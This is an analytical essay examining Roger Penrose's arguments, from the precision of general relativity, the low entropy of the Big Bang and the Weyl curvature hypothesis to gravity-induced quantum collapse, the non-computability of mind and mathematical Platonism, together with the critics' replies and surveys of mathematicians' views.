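Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, and one part in 10^14 of that is six millionths of a second, so the figure compares timing errors with the length of the whole record. A similar comparison for Newton's theory uses Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicts, while the planet travels through some 540 million. The error is about one part in 10^7, which is also the accuracy Penrose gives for Newton. But much of the agreement for the pulsar comes from the steadiness of its spin, and from masses and orbits that astronomers calculate from the pulses themselves. The test of gravitational waves is less exact. After twenty years the stars reach their closest approach about seventeen seconds earlier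 than they would on an unchanging orbit, and the measured rate of shrinking agrees with the predicted one to about 0.2 per cent, or one part in 500. This is an excellent result for such a subtle effect, but the figure of one part in 10^14 exaggerates how closely astronomers have checked what is new in Einstein's theory.

Penrose also uses the origin of general relativity to answer the objection that mathematics fits physics because physicists look for patterns in their data and keep whatever formulas agree. He says Einstein spent eight years or more on the theory with very little data, guided mainly by geometry and Galileo's principle that heavy and light objects fall together. Penrose concludes that Einstein revealed a structure that was already there in nature. The history is a little more complicated, because astronomers already knew about Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 Einstein had tried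 an earlier version of his theory on it and got the wrong answer. Still, he could not have adjusted the theory to fit a pulsar discovered in the 1970s.

Another part of Penrose's case is that deeper theories tend to use more elegant mathematics. Two observers who pass each other at great speed will see the same stars in different positions. According to special relativity, a short formula relates the two views, turning every exact circle of stars into another exact circle and preserving all angles. Newton's physics requires a more complicated formula and gives a less accurate answer. The relativistic transformations are also the symmetries of hyperbolic geometry, a non-Euclidean geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The shortfall is proportional to the triangle's area, a simpler rule than Euclid's geometry offers.

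Penrose liked hyperbolic geometry so much that he hoped the universe had it. Standard cosmology allowed space to be flat, hyperbolic, or closed like the surface of a sphere, and in 1995 there seemed to be too little matter for a closed universe. Penrose left out the cosmological constant, a term that Einstein had added to his equations and later regretted. He remarked that physicists would have to live with it if they were forced to bring it back. They did bring it back after 1998, when two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which the constant would explain. Later measurements indicate that space is flat or too nearly flat to tell the difference, so a slightly hyperbolic universe is still possible. In this case, though, elegance favoured an answer that the evidence has not supported. Judging how reliable a guide elegance is would require counting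 the beautiful theories that failed as well as successes such as general relativity.

### What a good fit supports

The physicist Eugene Wigner was as impressed as Penrose by how well mathematics fits the physical world. In his 1960 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, he called the fit a miracle and a gift that people neither understand nor deserve. One of his examples was Newton's law of gravity, which Newton could check to about 4 per cent but which proved accurate to better than one part in a million. But Wigner did not infer that a world of mathematical objects exists. He compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who keeps opening doors at the first or second attempt and begins to doubt whether each door has only one key. He also noted that theories known to be false, such as Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, gave alarmingly accurate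 results.

Penrose's own examples support this caution. Newton's theory is accurate to one part in 10^7, yet if Einstein is right, there is no force of the kind it describes. Euclid's geometry, as Penrose points out, also describes physical space extremely accurately, although space-time is slightly curved. Accuracy shows that the world resembles the mathematics in the respects tested so far, but the next theory may describe a quite different world while predicting almost the same measurements.

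Stephen Hawking, who had worked with Penrose on the mathematics of black holes and the Big Bang, was more sceptical than Wigner. In their debate, published as *The Nature of Space and Time* (1996) and reviewed by Leslie in *Big Bang to Big Crunch*, Hawking argued that the formulas of quantum theory are tools for prediction, and that people who call the theory incomplete mistake them for descriptions of reality. Plotnitsky sums up the dispute as Penrose's Platonism against Hawking's positivism, the view that it is pointless to ask anything about a theory except whether its predictions agree with observation. The philosopher Colin McGinn (McGinn, in *Stephen Hawking*) objects that positivism reduces reality to what human beings can find out with their senses. Penrose can add that if general relativity is only a tool, it is odd that it was developed by thinking about falling rocks and yet works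 so well on neutron stars. A positivist can decline to explain this, but it may still have an explanation.

One can also reject the Platonic world without being a positivist. One can hold that space-time really is curved as Einstein's equations specify, and that this structure is a feature of the physical world which mathematicians describe. The timing of the pulsar fits this view as well as it fits Penrose's, in which the structure also exists outside space and time. So the success of physics is good evidence against treating theories as mere tools, but it does not favour a separate world of mathematics over a physical world with its own mathematical structure.

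### How special the Big Bang was

The other half of Penrose's argument starts with the fact that a wine glass can fall off a table, smash and spill its wine. Nobody has seen the wine and the pieces reassemble themselves, although Newton's laws would allow it. The second law of thermodynamics describes this difference in terms of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which tends to increase.

Penrose explains entropy using phase space, an abstract space with an enormous number of dimensions, in which a single point records the position and momentum of every particle in a system. Physicists divide this space into regions, grouping together arrangements that look alike on a large scale. The entropy of a state is a constant times the logarithm of its region's volume. There are vastly more ways for a glass of wine to be broken and spilled than to be intact and full. A system moving through phase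 space will therefore enter larger and larger regions, with practically no chance of returning to the smaller ones.

This accounts for high entropy in the future, but not for low entropy in the past. Applied backwards, the same reasoning implies that a glass on a table most likely assembled itself from a mess on the carpet. In fact somebody put it there. That person's action had earlier causes, and the chain goes back through states of lower and lower entropy to the Big Bang.

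The early universe had low entropy even though it was a hot, almost uniform gas. The COBE satellite found that the radiation left over from it has almost exactly the spectrum of matter in thermal equilibrium, which for an ordinary gas is the state of highest entropy. Gravity changes which state has the highest entropy. A gas in a box spreads out as its entropy rises, but a large enough cloud of gas contracts under its own gravity into stars, some of which collapse into black holes, so uniform matter is in a very orderly state when gravity matters. Drees (1990), in *Philosophical Elements in Penrose's and Hawking's Research in Contemporary Cosmology*, summarises Penrose's conclusion that the low entropy was not in the matter, so it must have been in the geometry.

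Penrose estimated how low the early universe's entropy was by comparing it with the highest entropy the same matter could have had. The observable universe contains about 10^80 protons and neutrons. In the usual units, the background radiation supplies an entropy of about 10^8 for each of them, or about 10^88 in all.

For black holes he used a formula due to Jacob Bekenstein and Hawking, in which entropy is proportional to the area of the hole's horizon, the surface from behind which nothing escapes. The radius of the horizon is proportional to the mass of the hole, so the entropy is proportional to the square of the mass. A black hole as heavy as the Sun has an entropy of about 10^77. The Sun contains about 10^57 protons and neutrons, so the matter in the observable universe amounts to 10^23 Suns. The two extreme cases are:

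- 10^23 separate black holes, each as heavy as the Sun: 10^23 × 10^77 = 10^100.
- One black hole containing everything: (10^23)² × 10^77 = 10^123.

The blog The Rational Zealot (2014) gives Penrose's calculation in an equivalent form, 10^80 particles times an entropy of 10^43 each.

Since entropy is a logarithm, one has to undo it to get back to volumes. The region for the single black hole has a volume V of about 10^(10^123), and the region for the universe as it began has a volume W of at most 10^(10^88). Dividing one by the other means subtracting the exponents:

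V/W = 10^(10^123 − 10^88) ≈ 10^(10^123).

Subtracting 10^88 from 10^123 makes no practical difference, because 10^123 is 10^35 times larger. The online discussion *Phase space volume V Roger Penrose* quotes a passage from *The Emperor's New Mind* in which Penrose observes that one could equally use 10^101, his figure for the black holes in galaxies. With either figure, the universe began in a region that made up one part in 10^(10^123) of phase space. Written out in full, 10^(10^123) would have 10^123 zeros, far more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

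In his book and lecture, Penrose illustrates the figure with a cartoon of the Creator aiming a pin at a tiny spot in phase space. But he took it as a scientific problem and concluded that physicists need a new law. Drees quotes him as insisting that science has a duty to look for laws that explain such accuracy.

The arithmetic is easy to check, but its inputs are more doubtful. In *On being 'dead-alive'* (Times Higher Education, 1997), the physicist Brian Josephson objects that Penrose takes the black-hole formula out of its original context. It was derived for a hole with space around it, whereas the universe has no outside. Only a universe that eventually collapses would end as anything like a single black hole, and the accelerating expansion suggests that ours will not collapse. In a later paper, quoted in the discussion *Entropy of the initial state of the universe*, Penrose deals with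 an infinite universe by counting only a portion with about 10^80 protons and neutrons. In 1995 he said that the number would be infinite for the hyperbolic universe he favoured. So the famous exponent depends on how much of the universe one counts. Still, if one allows only black holes as heavy as the Sun, the result is one part in 10^(10^100), which is almost as remarkable.

It is also unclear whether the ratio is a probability, as Penrose calls it. The ratio measures how small a region of phase space is, and treating it as a probability assumes that every point in phase space was equally likely to be the starting point. The universe started only once, and nobody has a way to find out the odds. The uniformity of the beginning still needs an explanation, because the second law depends on it.

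Penrose finds two popular explanations for the universe's special beginning unsatisfactory. Some physicists argue that people could only find themselves in a universe that allows life. He answers that a much less special beginning would have been enough for that. Others appeal to inflation, the theory that the universe expanded by a huge factor in its first instant and so smoothed itself out. Penrose replies that if the universe began as a typical mess, expansion would have produced a larger mess. Inflation does predict that space should be flat, as it appears to be, and its supporters can say that it needs only one small smooth patch to start. But a smooth patch is already an unusual state, so part of his question remains unanswered.

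### The Weyl curvature hypothesis

Penrose's new law concerns the curvature of space-time, which can be divided into Weyl curvature and Ricci curvature. If an astronaut falls freely above the Earth, surrounded by a sphere of small particles that start at rest relative to the astronaut, the Earth pulls the nearer particles slightly harder than the farther ones and pulls those at the sides slightly inwards. The sphere becomes an ellipsoid, though its volume does not change at first. Weyl curvature describes this tidal effect, which also raises the ocean tides. If the sphere surrounded the Earth instead, its volume would begin to shrink, and Ricci curvature describes this shrinking. In Einstein's theory, Ricci curvature at a point depends only on the matter there, while Weyl curvature can exist in empty space.

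A perfectly uniform universe has no Weyl curvature, whereas in a black hole this curvature grows without limit. The Weyl curvature hypothesis is that it had to be zero, or very nearly zero, at the Big Bang, but that no such rule applies to the singularities where matter ends up. A singularity is a place where, according to general relativity, curvature becomes infinite. The hypothesis would explain both the uniformity of the early universe and the second law of thermodynamics. It would also rule out white holes, which are time-reversed black holes that emit matter unpredictably.

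The hypothesis is a conjecture that, Penrose says, does not follow from any known theory. According to Drees, Hawking called it "ad hoc" in 1985 and said that Penrose was putting in the direction of time by hand. Hawking preferred laws that treat past and future alike, and proposed that the universe has no boundary in time, much as the Earth's surface has no edge at the North Pole. Drees defends Penrose by arguing that this criticism presupposes Hawking's own outlook. Penrose puts the difference between past and future into the laws because he takes it to be a basic fact.

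This is a fair reply to the complaint about time, but it doesn't remove the suspicion that the hypothesis merely restates what it is supposed to explain. Physicists already knew that the early universe was smooth, and Penrose proposes a law requiring it to be smooth. He conceded in 1979 that readers might feel let down by this. Such a law becomes more convincing if it follows from a wider theory or leads to something new. In *Cycles of Time* (2010) he offered a wider theory, in which one universe follows another for ever and each Big Bang grows out of the smooth, thinned-out future of the previous one. Barbour notes in *Inside Penrose's universe* that Penrose himself warns readers that this is a little crazy.

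### From the Big Bang to collapse

General relativity breaks down at singularities, so most physicists expect a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine it with quantum mechanics, to replace it there. Penrose reasons that if the Weyl curvature hypothesis is true, this theory ought to imply it, and so must distinguish the beginning of time from the end, as the hypothesis does. Einstein's equations for general relativity and Schrödinger's equation for quantum mechanics do not make this distinction, but Penrose thinks that the quantum mechanical rule for collapse does treat past and future differently. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, he says he believes that general relativity will change quantum mechanics, whereas most physicists hope to fit gravity into quantum mechanics as it stands.

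Penrose argues that collapse has a direction in time, using the example of a lamp and a photocell with a half-silvered mirror between them. The mirror lets through half the light and reflects the rest towards a wall. If the lamp emits a photon, the chance that the photocell will register it is one half. Applied backwards, the quantum rule gives a registered photon a one-half chance of having come from the lamp and an equal chance of having come out of a wall on the other side of the mirror. In fact, the photon almost certainly came from the lamp, since laboratory walls do not shoot out photons like that.

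The difference is real, but it may have nothing to do with collapse. The lamp is hot enough to emit such photons and the walls are too cold. These temperature differences exist only because entropy was low in the past. According to Drees, Penrose acknowledged that physicists can describe a series of quantum measurements without favouring either direction of time. So the asymmetry could be another effect of the special Big Bang, and the quantum rules need not be asymmetric as well.

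Penrose based a further argument on Hawking's thought experiment about an enormous sealed box whose contents, over immense periods, sometimes collapse into a black hole that later evaporates. Many different collections of matter would produce the same black hole, so as the contents of the box move through phase space, many paths merge and the volume they occupy shrinks. But by a standard theorem of mechanics, this volume never changes. If white holes existed, paths could spread out again from them, but the Weyl curvature hypothesis excludes white holes. Penrose proposed that the collapse of quantum superpositions makes up the loss. One state can collapse to several different results, so a single path branches into many, and on average this branching would balance the merging.

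The idea is an ingenious way to connect the Big Bang to quantum measurement, but it depends on black holes destroying information about what falls into them. In the debate reported in Scientific American's *The Nature of Space and Time*, Hawking held that the information was gone for good, and Penrose held that collapse put an equal amount back. Hawking changed his mind in 2004, and most physicists who work on the subject now think that the information survives. If so, the volume never shrinks and collapse has nothing to balance. Even if Penrose is right about the loss, an average balance in a box does not show when any particular superposition will collapse.

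A particle in a superposition of two places has two slightly different gravitational fields, and so two slightly different space-times. Penrose separately proposed that the superposition collapses when the difference reaches roughly one graviton, the smallest unit of a gravitational field. He later replaced this criterion with a formula for how long collapse should take. Times Higher Education calls the argument "very tenuous", and Josephson jokes that for Penrose nature abhors indefiniteness in space and time more than it abhors cats that are both dead and alive. The joke is a little hard on him, because the measurement problem exists whether or not it has anything to do with black holes. Physics World's *On the road with Roger Penrose* (2004) likewise warns that adding physical effects to cure philosophical vagueness is a "tricky game", but credits him with proposing an experiment.

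### From collapse to the mind

Penrose thinks the known laws of physics are probably computable, apart from some unusual cases. Chaotic systems such as the weather do not provide the non-computable physics he is looking for. Tiny errors in the starting data grow until prediction becomes impossible in practice, but a computer with exact data could still work out what happens. He says chaos in effect adds randomness, which a brain could not use to do anything beyond computation.

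The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* explains that Penrose distinguishes a weak and a strong version of his view that no computer could simulate the conscious brain. In the weak version, the non-computable processes lie in known physics. In the strong version, which he holds, they belong to physics nobody has yet discovered. He cites work by Robert Geroch and James Hartle as a hint that quantum gravity might be non-computable. Their approach requires classifying four-dimensional spaces, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two such spaces have the same overall shape.

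This is a hope more than a conjecture. In the standard theory, the result of a collapse is random, and Penrose's remark about chaos applies to random results too. He needs a rule that no computer can follow but that the brain can exploit, and it must also reproduce the ordinary quantum probabilities wherever physicists have checked them. Nothing in the cosmology suggests such a rule. He expects one because he believes that mathematical understanding is non-computable. Since he is inferring the physics from the mind here, the entropy of the Big Bang cannot be evidence that people think in ways that computers do not.

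Penrose also needed a place in the brain where the new physics could act. In 1989 he suggested the small spines through which nerve cells connect. These can grow or shrink within seconds, strengthening or weakening a connection. He proposed that many patterns of growth might exist in superposition until the differences between them became large enough for collapse to select one, and a conscious thought would emerge. He compared this to the growth of quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form patterns that ordinary crystals cannot. He thought quasicrystals could not grow by adding one atom at a time. He called these ideas tentative and said his main argument did not depend on them. He also noted that the brain seemed too hot to preserve delicate quantum states for long.

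### Hawking, Shimony and Cartwright reply

*The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (Cambridge University Press, 1997), the published version of Penrose's Tanner Lectures, includes commentaries by Hawking and two philosophers of science, Abner Shimony and Nancy Cartwright. Penrose answers all three in the final chapter.

Hawking titled his commentary "Objections of an Unashamed Reductionist". Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* quotes his best-known objection, that Penrose seemed to argue that consciousness is a mystery and quantum gravity is another, "so they must be related". The objection leaves out Penrose's reasoning from black holes to collapse and his argument that thought is not computable. But it describes the last step well, because Penrose has no independent evidence that quantum gravity is non-computable or that the brain uses it.

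Penrose dismisses the objection and says that he and Hawking really disagree about quantum mechanics. Hawking accepted the many-worlds interpretation, in which the wave function never collapses. Penrose is right that much depends on this disagreement, because without collapse he loses the only place he has found for non-computable physics. However, someone could agree with Penrose that collapse is a real event caused by gravity and still agree with Hawking that it has nothing to do with consciousness.

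Shimony was more sympathetic. He praised Penrose's technical expertise and daring, but he wanted mind to have a more basic place in nature. According to Times Higher Education, his proposal draws on the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, who held that something like mentality is present at the most basic level of nature. Shimony suggested applying quantum concepts such as superposition and entanglement directly to minds, or to entities with a primitive "protomentality". In such a "quantum psychology", a developed mind might decide whether Schrödinger's cat is dead or alive.

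Penrose had already given his reasons for resisting this last idea in his 1990 summary, when he discussed Wigner's similar suggestion that quantum mechanics changes when conscious beings are involved. On that view, quantum states would never collapse in parts of the universe without conscious creatures, and planets there would have superpositions of many different kinds of weather. Penrose found this picture "very lopsided". His objection is persuasive against making minds the cause of collapse, but weaker against protomentality, which Shimony could suppose exists everywhere, even on empty planets. Shimony would still have to say what protomentality does that a physicist could detect.

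Cartwright (1997), in *Why Physics?*, asks why Penrose expects physics, and not biology, to explain the mind. Her commentary belongs to a wider campaign against the idea that physics is the queen of the sciences. In *Physics can't deal with reality's complexity*, she argues that physics governs only small, easily modelled parts of reality, and that scientists working on complicated real problems use it alongside many other disciplines.

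Penrose's point about lopsidedness also applies here, because special laws of biology would make matter behave differently in living things. But Cartwright can accept that atoms are the same everywhere and still doubt that the laws physicists establish in carefully controlled conditions determine everything that happens outside those conditions. If she is right, even a sound argument that no computer could match human understanding would not require physicists to change quantum mechanics, since the explanation might lie in how living brains develop and learn. Penrose needs his belief that mathematical laws govern every physical event to rule this out. The precision of general relativity gives that belief some support, but the evidence comes from neutron stars and planets, which are among the simplest systems physicists study.

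## Mathematicians' experience as evidence for a Platonic world

The success of physics fits equally well with a separate world of mathematics and with a physical world that has its own mathematical structure. Pure mathematics may be better evidence for deciding between these views. Much of it has no known use in physics, yet mathematicians rarely feel free to decide what is true in it. Penrose relies on this experience in the opening chapter of *The Road to Reality*.

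### Explorers and proofs

In a book extract in Patheos' *The intriguing mystery of mathematics and physical law*, Penrose writes that people who work in mathematics usually feel they are "merely explorers in a world that lies far beyond themselves". His main reason for trusting this feeling is proof. *Two examples of the relation between the contemporary science and Plato* (Antonello, 2016) summarises his argument that once the Pythagoreans had introduced proof, people could make assertions that hold as firmly today as they did then. Individual minds are unreliable and often disagree, so Penrose thinks that such lasting agreement must depend on something outside them. He considers the alternative that mathematics consists of the ideas on which everyone in their right mind agrees, but objects that this is circular because one would need an external standard to tell who is in their right mind.

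The Kraków philosopher Grygiel suspects that Penrose's reasoning is circular. Penrose accepts that a proof counts as valid once mathematicians find it convincing, but he also holds that every theorem is true whether or not anybody proves it. Grygiel points out that Penrose has no independent way to tell whether what convinces mathematicians also holds in the Platonic world. For example, after Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, a colleague found a gap by going through the steps, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it with further steps, all without comparing the proof with the Platonic world. In Grygiel's view, Penrose tries to supply the missing check with his interpretation of Gödel's theorem.

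Penrose infers a Platonic world from the agreement among mathematicians, then uses that world to explain their agreement. This circularity is not a problem if he offers the Platonic world only as the best explanation of the agreement. Scientists also infer atoms from observations and then use atoms to explain the same observations. But his explanation then has to be better than the alternatives.

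### More than anyone put in

Penrose's favourite example is the Mandelbrot set, a shape in the plane of complex numbers. A complex number has the form x + iy, where x and y are ordinary numbers and i is a square root of −1, and one can plot it as a point x units across and y units up. To find out whether a number c belongs to the set, start with 0 and keep squaring the latest result and adding c. Mathematicians write this rule as z → z² + c. If the results stay within some fixed distance of 0, then c belongs to the set. For example:

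- c = 1 gives 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on without limit, so 1 is outside the set.
- c = −1 gives 0, −1, 0, −1 for ever, so −1 is in the set.
- c = i gives 0, i, −1 + i, −i, −1 + i, −i and so on, so i is in the set.

A plot of the points in the Mandelbrot set shows a heart-shaped body with discs attached, smaller discs attached to those, and fine tendrils with tiny, slightly distorted copies of the whole shape along them. Magnifying the edge always reveals more detail. According to *The Emperor's New Mind*, Benoit Mandelbrot thought his computer was malfunctioning when he first saw hints of this structure. In his 1990 summary of the book, Penrose compares exploring the set by computer to exploring the moon with a rover.

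An example that Penrose doesn't use illustrates his point. When c is 0.25, repeatedly applying the rule "square it and add c" gives results that creep up towards one half and never reach it. When c is slightly larger, the results pass one half and eventually grow without limit. They first exceed 2 at the 30th step with c = 0.26, at the 312th with c = 0.2501, at the 3,140th with c = 0.250001 and at the 31,414th with c = 0.25000001. These step counts increasingly match the digits of π as c gets closer to 0.25, although nobody who wrote down the rule was thinking about circles.

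The Mandelbrot set is distinct from computer drawings of it, which can be wrong. For example, a program that stopped testing each point after a thousand steps would wrongly include 0.250001. Penrose conjectured in 1989 that no algorithm can decide, for every point, whether it belongs to the set, although computers can approximate the set very well.

The mathematician Barry Mazur opens *Mathematical Platonism and its Opposites* (2008) with Huckleberry Finn and Jim arguing about whether somebody made the stars. Huck thinks they just happened, because "it would have took too long to make so many". Penrose's argument from the Mandelbrot set is rather similar, but it is weaker in one respect, because someone who makes up a rule gets all its consequences at once, while someone who made the stars might have had to make them one at a time. The appearance of π in the set is surprising but not inexplicable,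 since it follows from the rule by a proof.

Complex numbers are Penrose's other main example. Italian algebraists of the sixteenth century used square roots of negative numbers as a trick for solving cubic equations. Rafael Bombelli considered x³ = 15x + 4. One solution is 4, since 64 = 60 + 4, but the standard formula gives the cube root of 2 + √−121 plus the cube root of 2 − √−121, which looks like nonsense. Bombelli kept calculating anyway. In modern notation, √−121 is 11i, and the two cube roots are 2 + i and 2 − i, which add up to 4.

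Including i turned out to give every polynomial equation a solution, not just the ones that led people to introduce it. Grygiel describes other results that Penrose says come "for free". For instance, if a function of complex numbers has a rate of change throughout a region, so does its rate of change, and so on for ever. This is not true of functions of ordinary numbers.

Some 350 years after Bombelli, physicists needed complex numbers for quantum theory. The numbers a and b in the superposition a·up + b·down are generally complex, and the ratio b/a fixes the direction of the electron's spin. A ratio of 1 means right, −1 means left, and i and −i mean forwards and backwards. If a and b had to be real numbers, the spin could point only up, down, left, right or somewhere between them. Complex numbers give exactly one ratio for every direction in space, if infinity counts as the ratio for down.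 Grygiel notes that the same correspondence appears in relativity, where an observer can label each star in the sky with a complex number. Penrose writes that nature is "as impressed by the scope and the consistency of the complex-number system" as people are.

Part of this has a simple explanation. Multiplying by i rotates a point a quarter turn around 0, so repeated multiplication takes 1 to i, −1, −i and back to 1. Complex numbers therefore describe rotation, and are likely to be useful wherever something turns or oscillates, as quantum states do. They also need not be more mysterious than ordinary numbers. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton treated them as pairs of ordinary numbers with the multiplication rule (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc), which makes (0, 1) × (0, 1) equal to (−1, 0). It is still striking that complex numbers, first used as a trick for solving cubic equations,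 also describe rotation.

Penrose accepts that mathematicians invent some things, such as an inelegant construction that somebody devises to prove one result and nobody finds another use for. He thinks the case for discovery is strongest when a structure turns out to contain much more than people put into it. Computability is another of his examples of discovery. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church, Gödel and others proposed quite different definitions of what a step-by-step method can do, and all of them proved to be equivalent. This seems to me better evidence than the Mandelbrot set, because several people reached the same idea from different starting points. But they were all trying to describe something people already did, which was to follow rules, so one could expect successful descriptions to agree.

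Some things that people plainly made up also pass the test of giving more than was put into them. The English mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life around 1970, after trying many other sets of rules. It is played on a grid of squares, each live or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. Players soon found patterns that glide across the grid, and Conway and others showed that some patterns can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Penrose could reply that the game was already in the Platonic world and that Conway picked it out. But then the ugly constructions would have been there too, and richness would no longer separate discoveries from inventions.

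The physicist Carlo Rovelli turns this difficulty into a dilemma in *Michelangelo's Stone* (2015). If the Platonic world contains all possible mathematics, it is like a block of marble that contains every possible statue, and the achievement lies in choosing what to carve. If it contains only the interesting mathematics, it depends on what interests people. Penrose should accept the first option, because the mathematics that people choose not to explore can still exist. Rovelli's argument therefore does not refute the Platonic world, but it shows that its existence can't explain why people have the mathematics they have.

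Penrose writes that beauty guides mathematicians' choices, drives them towards discoveries and is a powerful guide to truth. He suspects that unexpected beauty is largely why they believe in an external Platonic world. The evidence on beauty is mixed. *Multifaceted Conceptions of Mathematics among Mathematics, Engineering, and Economics Faculty* (Gleason and Keller, 2026) cites studies by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein in which mathematicians agreed little about which proofs were beautiful, did not associate beauty with simplicity, and were swayed by other people's opinions. It also cites research that links judgements of beauty to understanding and finds the links independent of regional culture. Penrose acknowledges that beauty is often ambiguous. Grygiel quotes his admission that his preference for a hyperbolic universe was "based only on ideology" and that he could withdraw it.

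### Platonist or Pythagorean

Penrose's enthusiasm for complex numbers led another Polish philosopher, Mateusz Hohol, to call him a "complex Pythagorean" in 2009. According to most textbooks, the Pythagoreans thought that things consisted of whole numbers, after noticing that strings sound harmonious when their lengths are in simple ratios. Grygiel doubts that the label fits. Penrose hesitates to identify the physical world with the mathematical one, so he is not a Pythagorean in the textbook sense.

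Grygiel also considers a different account of the Pythagoreans by Dembiński, a scholar of ancient philosophy who thinks that the textbooks rely on Aristotle's biased reports. According to Dembiński, they traced the harmony of the universe to two principles, the Limit and the Unlimited, and used numbers only to describe it. Penrose shares their interest in patterns, but he thinks mathematics is the foundation of the patterns and not merely a description of them. Grygiel concludes that we learn very little about Penrose from the label.

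The label "Platonist" is also historically inexact. In Dembiński's account, Plato ranked mathematical objects below his ideal forms and regarded them as constructions of the human intellect. Plato's successor Speusippus held that numbers exist separately and are eternal and unchanging, and his successor Xenocrates regarded mathematics as the fabric of the universe. Grygiel places Penrose closest to Speusippus. Tegmark, who holds that the universe is a mathematical structure, would belong with Xenocrates.

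If brains were mathematical objects, it might be easier to see how they could know mathematics. But Penrose keeps the worlds separate, so he has to explain how a mind in one world can learn about another.

### What mathematicians report

Many great mathematicians share Penrose's feeling. Gödel thought that people have something like a perception of mathematical objects. The French mathematician Alain Connes, whom Antonello cites, describes the Platonist attitude as the belief in a mathematical reality that exists before anyone works out the concepts. Alexander Grothendieck wrote that nobody can invent the structure of a mathematical object, only bring it patiently to light, although mathematicians constantly invent the language to express it. His remarks appear in *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021), as do some by Conway. Conway says that all mathematicians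 believe they discover the mathematical world, which implies a feeling that there is an ideal world, but he adds, "I don't really believe that."

Conway's remark is the most useful of these, because he reports the experience without accepting the conclusion. Einstein did not accept it either. *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory* quotes him calling the series of whole numbers "obviously an invention of the human mind". The geometer Mikhail Gromov refuses to take sides. In *Misha Gromov's answer to the question* (2011), he compares asking whether people invent or discover mathematics to an ancient geographer asking whether the Earth rests on a whale or on four elephants. He thinks mathematicians are equally far from asking the right questions.

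Mathematicians' sense that they discover their results is not strong evidence for a Platonic world, because people working within invented rules seem to feel the same way. Enthusiasts of the Game of Life, for example, search for new patterns and cannot change how a pattern behaves by wishing. The experience does count against the idea that mathematics is a matter of opinion, because mathematicians cannot change a result by changing their minds.

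### Surveys of philosophers and mathematicians

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked professional philosophers about abstract objects. Of the 1,639 respondents, who could pick more than one answer, 38 per cent chose Platonism, 42 per cent nominalism and 21 per cent something else (*Survey Results*). Of the 600 who answered a separate question about the foundations of mathematics, only 6 per cent chose formalism, the view that mathematics is a matter of manipulating symbols according to rules, and 23 per cent were undecided. Platonism was not a listed option there, but it was the most common view among the 58 people who wrote in an alternative.

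It is harder to find out what mathematicians think. Piippo (2012), in *mathematical platonism*, quotes the writer Jim Holt, who estimates that about two-thirds are Platonists and calls this figure typical but disputed. Löwe, Müller and Müller-Hill point out that such statements, which philosophers make freely, are empirical claims. Existing surveys do not support the estimate very well.

In the 1990s Stefan Grigutsch and Günter Törner surveyed 119 university mathematicians from German-speaking countries at an annual meeting. They report in *World views of mathematics held by university teachers of mathematics science* that the mathematicians agreed weakly to very weakly with the Platonist statements, and most with statements that described mathematics as a process of creating and trying things out. Future teachers were more Platonist. In *Mathematical worldviews and preferences for learning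 styles of student teachers*, Kruse, Girnat and Wolff (2025) surveyed 188 students at the University of Hildesheim, whose average score for Platonism was 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 4. They rated statements such as "Mathematical laws have always existed independently of humans."

A nominalist could accept that statement, taking it to mean that the laws would hold even if there were no people. Someone who disagreed might be objecting to the word "existed". A mathematician's answer may therefore be weak evidence about whether mathematical objects exist.

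Leone Burton's interviews with seventy research mathematicians better separate belief in the objectivity of mathematics from belief in a Platonic world. Burton reports in *Epistemology, Philosophy and Pedagogy of Mathematics* that only about a tenth of them did not regard mathematical knowledge as objective. The others, who included both Platonists and formalists, thought of it as fixed, certain and independent of particular people. So mathematicians largely agree that mathematics is objective but disagree about whether a world of mathematical objects makes it so. Penrose's appeal to their common experience therefore supports objectivity much better than it supports a Platonic world.

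More recent surveys have hardly addressed the question. Gleason and Keller had 36 academics at one American university, nine of them research mathematicians, choose between pairs of statements about mathematics. The statement that the research mathematicians ranked highest was about logical systems that people developed to explain the world. This wording suggests invention more than discovery, but Gleason and Keller were studying how disciplines differ, not whether numbers exist, and nine people are too few to support a conclusion.

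### What brain scans add

For their 2016 paper *Origins of the Brain Networks for Advanced Mathematics in Expert Mathematicians*, Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of fifteen professional mathematicians and fifteen academics from other fields as they judged short spoken statements true, false or meaningless. In the mathematicians, statements from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated much the same regions at the sides, back and front of the brain. These regions overlapped with those that respond to numbers and simple sums, and were largely separate from those that handle language. Statements about other subjects, such as history, did activate language areas.

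Amalric, Isabelle Denghien and Dehaene followed this up in 2018 with three blind mathematicians and found largely the same network. Advanced mathematics therefore does not seem to depend on having seen diagrams or written symbols. In 2014, Semir Zeki and colleagues had fifteen mathematicians rate the beauty of sixty formulas. A region behind the forehead that also responds to beautiful music and paintings was more active when the mathematicians found a formula more beautiful.

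These results count against the idea that mathematics is just a way of talking. They also suggest that advanced mathematics grows out of a sense of number that people have long before they study it, which would help to explain why so many cultures arrived at the same arithmetic. But they do not show that mathematicians are in contact with anything. Similarly, a brain scan could not prove that a woman was looking at a tree, because she might be imagining one. People know that trees affect brains because they can trace how light from a tree reaches the eye and leads to activity in the brain. If mathematical objects have no effects, there is nothing similar to trace, and the scans would look the same whether or not the objects existed.

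### How a mind could know about numbers

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made this problem famous in his 1973 paper *Mathematical Truth*. He compared "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The sentences look alike, so it is natural to think that both are true because such cities and such numbers exist. But people know about cities because cities affect them, through sight, maps and the reports of travellers, whereas numbers, as Platonists describe them, do not affect anyone. The account that makes best sense of mathematical truth therefore seems to make mathematical knowledge impossible.

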